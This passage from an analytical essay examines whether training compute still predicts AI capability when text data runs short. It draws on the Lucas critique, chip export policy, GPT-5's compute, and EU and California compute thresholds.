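When data is limited, a hundredfold increase in compute brings only the improvement that a 19-fold increase would have brought on the earlier trend. The trend line would have fitted the earlier runs perfectly, so this shortfall can't be predicted from how well the line fits. Repeating the training text for a few epochs would remove most of the shortfall at ten times the compute, but much less of it at a thousand times.

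### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described the same problem in economic models. Because inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions in the past, those models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas showed how such a relation could fit the data well and still be useless for judging that policy.

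In his example, each producer sees the price of their own goods straight away but has to guess how much prices have risen in general. If prices rise more than producers expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand and produce more:

$$\text{output} = \text{normal output} + k \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose inflation averages 2% for many years and producers come to expect it. Because expected inflation never changes, a regression of output on inflation absorbs it into the constant and shows only that output rises with inflation. If the government then raises inflation to 6% permanently, producers come to expect 6% and output returns to normal. In the regression of capability on compute, the growth of text is like expected inflation, because it was steady enough for forecasters to leave it out.

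Lucas also argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting isn't evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy. Forecasters at the time kept adjusting their models to recent errors, which is why the Wharton model's forecasts were better than those its published equations alone would have produced. Someone who refits the line relating compute to capability every few months could likewise predict the next model quite well even while the slope is changing. That success wouldn't show what would happen if a government halved a developer's compute.

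The comparison is not exact, because Lucas was mainly concerned with people who change their behaviour in response to a policy change, and in a footnote he separated this from changes in technology. Running out of text is closer to a change in technology. But his argument applies directly to how developers respond. A developer who loses access to chips may train smaller models for longer or look for methods that need less compute, and a line fitted to its earlier models can't predict how well that will work.

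### Confusing a shortage of text with the effects of chip policy

Suppose a government restricts exports of AI chips, and a year later models from the affected country improve more slowly. The export rule may have caused the slowdown, but the country's developers may also have run out of good text at about that time. If a regression includes only compute, its estimate of the rule's effect would also include any effect of the text shortage.

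A data limit can also make the rule look less effective than it is. The developer with more chips reaches the limit first, so its progress slows first and the other developer can catch up even if the gap in compute stays the same. The values below use the same formula as before and assume that the two developers have the same text and methods but a hundredfold difference in compute.

| Follower's compute, relative to the limit | Leader's compute | Leader's advantage, in equivalent compute |
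|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1 | 100 times |
| 1/10 | 10 | 64 times |
| 1 | 100 | 19 times |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 times |

The gap in capability may therefore be smaller than the gap in compute suggests. This is an inference from a formula fitted to small models, not a measured effect of any export rule.

The leader's real advantage would probably be larger. Most ways of getting more out of a fixed corpus, including ensembles, generated text and reinforcement learning, take a lot of compute, so the leader can use them more. Research also requires chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A developer with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it may find better methods later than the leader does, even if extra compute would add little to its final run.

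Several observations would help to separate the two causes:

| Observation | If chips are short | If text is short |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with unrestricted access to chips | Progress continues as before | They slow down too, probably first |
| Compute of the affected developers | Stops growing or grows more slowly | Keeps growing while progress slows |
| Effect of a large new source of good text | Small | Large, even with the same compute |
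| Effect of more chips | Large | Small, unless methods also improve |
| Training choices | Smaller models and shorter runs | More epochs and more generated text |
| Pattern across subjects | Similar slowdown in most subjects | Earliest where text is scarce |

The order in which developers slow down is probably the most useful of these, because the two explanations predict opposite orders. But leaders and followers also differ in skill, money and access to private text, so one comparison between two countries wouldn't show which explanation is right. A developer could produce better evidence by training the same kind of model with half the text and then with half the compute. Outsiders would at least need to know each developer's training compute, unique tokens and number of epochs.

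### The case that the link is weakening

For several years, each new GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Other developers show a similar pattern. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 56 over the same period. But the largest runs didn't always produce the best models. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly beat the best models from competing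 developers.

A shortage of text could partly explain why OpenAI trained a smaller model for GPT-5, but it didn't force that choice on its own. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to stay on the earlier trend. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass with that much compute takes about 58 trillion tokens, close to the low estimate of 60 trillion for all usable public text. With four epochs, 14 trillion unique tokens would have been enough, and developers already had corpora of that size.

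Epoch AI gives a different main reason, which is that the methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. These models write out long solutions before answering. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. The tenfold estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark.

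OpenAI still had to choose between post-training a smaller model and a larger one. A larger model would have needed more time and more compute for experiments, and competitors were pressing the company to release a model soon. Data may also have mattered, since scaling post-training further could have required problems and environments that OpenAI didn't have. The GPT-5 episode is therefore good evidence that the compute used in the final training run has become a poor guide to capability, but weak evidence that a shortage of web text is the reason.

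### The case that compute still buys capability

GPT-4.5's benchmark scores suggest that larger pretraining runs still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow fitted a line to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve, and compute explains more of the difference in scores than it would for models released years apart. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored about as well as the extended line predicted, or slightly better.

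If Meta trained the other models on roughly the same 15 trillion tokens as the 70-billion-parameter one, this comparison mostly shows what a larger model gains from the same text. It would then support the view that developers can keep making progress by increasing model size after the supply of text stops growing. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and a developer can match the trend in benchmark scores and still be disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

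The link between compute and capability looks even stronger when we count all the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These figures come from press reports and are uncertain, but they are consistent with developers moving compute from the final training run to other uses, rather than finding it useless.

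The shift to post-training may also have been a one-time opportunity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute, so further gains should again require large increases in the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. There are no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check this prediction or extend the comparison beyond 2025.

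### The case that the link was never stable

Sceptics can argue that the link between compute and capability was never dependable, even without a data limit. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute because DeepMind divided it better between model size and text. Reasoning methods then changed the relation again, by about a factor of ten on Epoch AI's estimate. It is also unclear what counts as "training compute". When a large model generates training text for a smaller one, Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

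These objections are convincing against a single line drawn through models from different years and developers, but much less so against comparisons in which the methods stay the same. Hoffmann and colleagues could predict how well Chinchilla would do from hundreds of smaller runs, and the Llama 3 models also followed a clear trend. The effect of compute seems stable for a given method and supply of text. A regression across the whole industry combines that effect with changes in everything else, which is the situation Lucas warned about.

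The record since 2024 therefore fits a mixture of these views. The compute used in the final training run has become less informative about capability, but total compute probably still matters a great deal. Public evidence can't show how much of this change is due to a shortage of text.

### Why steady progress doesn't show that text is plentiful

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was still rising by about 14 to 15 points a year in September 2026. A serious, unsolved shortage of text that began several years earlier should have slowed that rise. But the rise doesn't rule out a shortage that is recent or that developers have found ways around.

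One reason is that the effect starts small. Suppose that a fivefold annual increase in pretraining compute accounted for all of a 14-point annual gain, and that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of equivalent compute. If text then stops growing and models make a single pass over it, the formula behind the earlier tables gives gains of about 12 points in the first year, 9 in the second and 6 in the third. A drop from 14 to 12 would be hard to notice in an index that depends on when a few companies release their models.

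Better methods can also hide the shortage for longer. After three years, the developer in this example would have 125 times the compute but only the capability that 21 times the compute would have given on the old line, a shortfall of about six times. A single improvement worth ten times the pretraining compute, which is Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning methods, would more than make up for this, but it would not cover the shortfall of 20 times after the fourth year.

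The index combines all the causes of progress, so its total can stay constant even when the parts change a lot. More useful evidence of whether text is scarce would be how many epochs developers use, how much of their training text is model-generated, and how much a new source of human text improves their results. Developers may use generated text because it works better than ordinary web pages, so even a large share of it wouldn't prove a shortage.

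### What legal thresholds count

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class with extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still has this figure. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations used in training.

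In *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, lawmakers describe compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total compute.

In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly changes its parameters. It also lists several exceptions. The table combines this guidance with the text of SB 53.

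| Use of compute | EU guidance | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated epochs | Counts, by implication | Counts, by implication |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, by implication | Counts explicitly |
| Generating private training text | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating text that is publicly available | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
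| Training a separate reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Neither text mentions epochs, but every pass over the corpus changes the model's parameters. The European Commission suggests estimating compute as 6 × N × D, where D is the total number of tokens used in training, so a tenth pass over a document adds as much to the estimate as the first. Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, though the guidance doesn't mention it by name. The compute used to generate the model's own attempts probably counts too, since the guidance covers the generation of private training data.

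For generated text, the compute count depends on details that have little to do with capability. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, but need not count any of it if the same samples are publicly available. The guidance also partly answers Epoch AI's question about larger models, because developers need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation.

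That exception matters for methods that use more compute to make do with less text. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one and kept most of the ensemble's advantage. If a developer did this at a much larger scale, the compute used to train the eight original models apparently wouldn't count, even though the improvement came from them. Two models with the same official compute figure could then have taken very different amounts of compute to produce.

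If the supply of text stops growing and developers all make one pass over similar corpora, D is about the same for everyone. Training compute then depends mainly on active parameters, so a compute threshold also acts as a limit on them. With 36 trillion tokens, a model passes the EU threshold at about 46 billion active parameters and the California threshold at about 460 billion. Making two passes over the same text halves both sizes.

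The thresholds can then be wrong in both directions. A developer that ran out of text at 10²⁵ FLOP and used 10²⁶ FLOP for one pass over that text would get a model worth only about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the old standard. But if Epoch AI's example of cheaper post-training also holds for operations, a developer could match an older 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU threshold. The second error is more worrying for a safety rule because it leaves out capable models.

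The EU rules partly guard against this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering, among other things, the quality or size of its training data, its autonomy and its number of users. It can also accept or reject a developer's arguments against classifying a model above the threshold. The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into training on top of an open model. If the other 15% is the original training, the added compute was almost six times the original, well above this limit.

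Lawmakers have practical reasons to keep using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while benchmark scores are available only afterwards. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The law requires it to consider whether developers can know in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria fairly well. Developers could also report unique tokens and epochs, which would show whether a higher compute figure reflects more text or only more passes over the same text.

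The EU may soon change its threshold for a different reason. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. If the threshold were raised, the rule would cover fewer models, but compute would be no better a measure of what they can do.

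### How long-range forecasts treat text

Forecasts that extrapolate capability from compute assume, usually implicitly, that the supply of text or a good substitute will keep growing. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of public text, including repeated use, was enough for a compute-optimal training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They expected developers to reach that limit in 2028.

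They then used a Chinchilla law to estimate what would happen if models kept growing on the same text. The gains levelled off at what "up to two additional orders of magnitude" of compute-optimal scaling would bring. It is easy to misread this as saying that progress would continue normally until compute had grown another hundredfold. In fact, the whole gain from unlimited compute would equal the gain from a hundredfold increase with growing text. The limit can be calculated directly from the Chinchilla constants:

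$$m_{\max} = \left(\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha\beta}}$$

The corrected constants give 56, and the ones Lovelace and colleagues fitted to FineWeb give about 150, so "about two orders of magnitude" is a fair summary. But a hundredfold increase in compute would be worth only 19 times as much under the corrected constants. The calculation also leaves out overfitting.

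Villalobos and colleagues nevertheless didn't forecast a halt. They argued that progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, such as better synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, or learning more from each token. They expected some of these to succeed because developers were spending far more on compute than on data and would shift money towards data as data became scarce. This economic argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how much text the new methods can replace.

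A forecaster can show that uncertainty by projecting compute and unique text separately. For a developer with 100 times the compute needed to reach the limit, the one-pass formula gives the equivalent of 19 times the compute, while perfect substitutes for new text would give the full 100. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two values differ by about one year of progress. At 1,000 times the compute, the values are 34 and 1,000, a difference of about two years. Assumptions about text therefore matter much more for forecasts far beyond the limit than for predictions about the next model.
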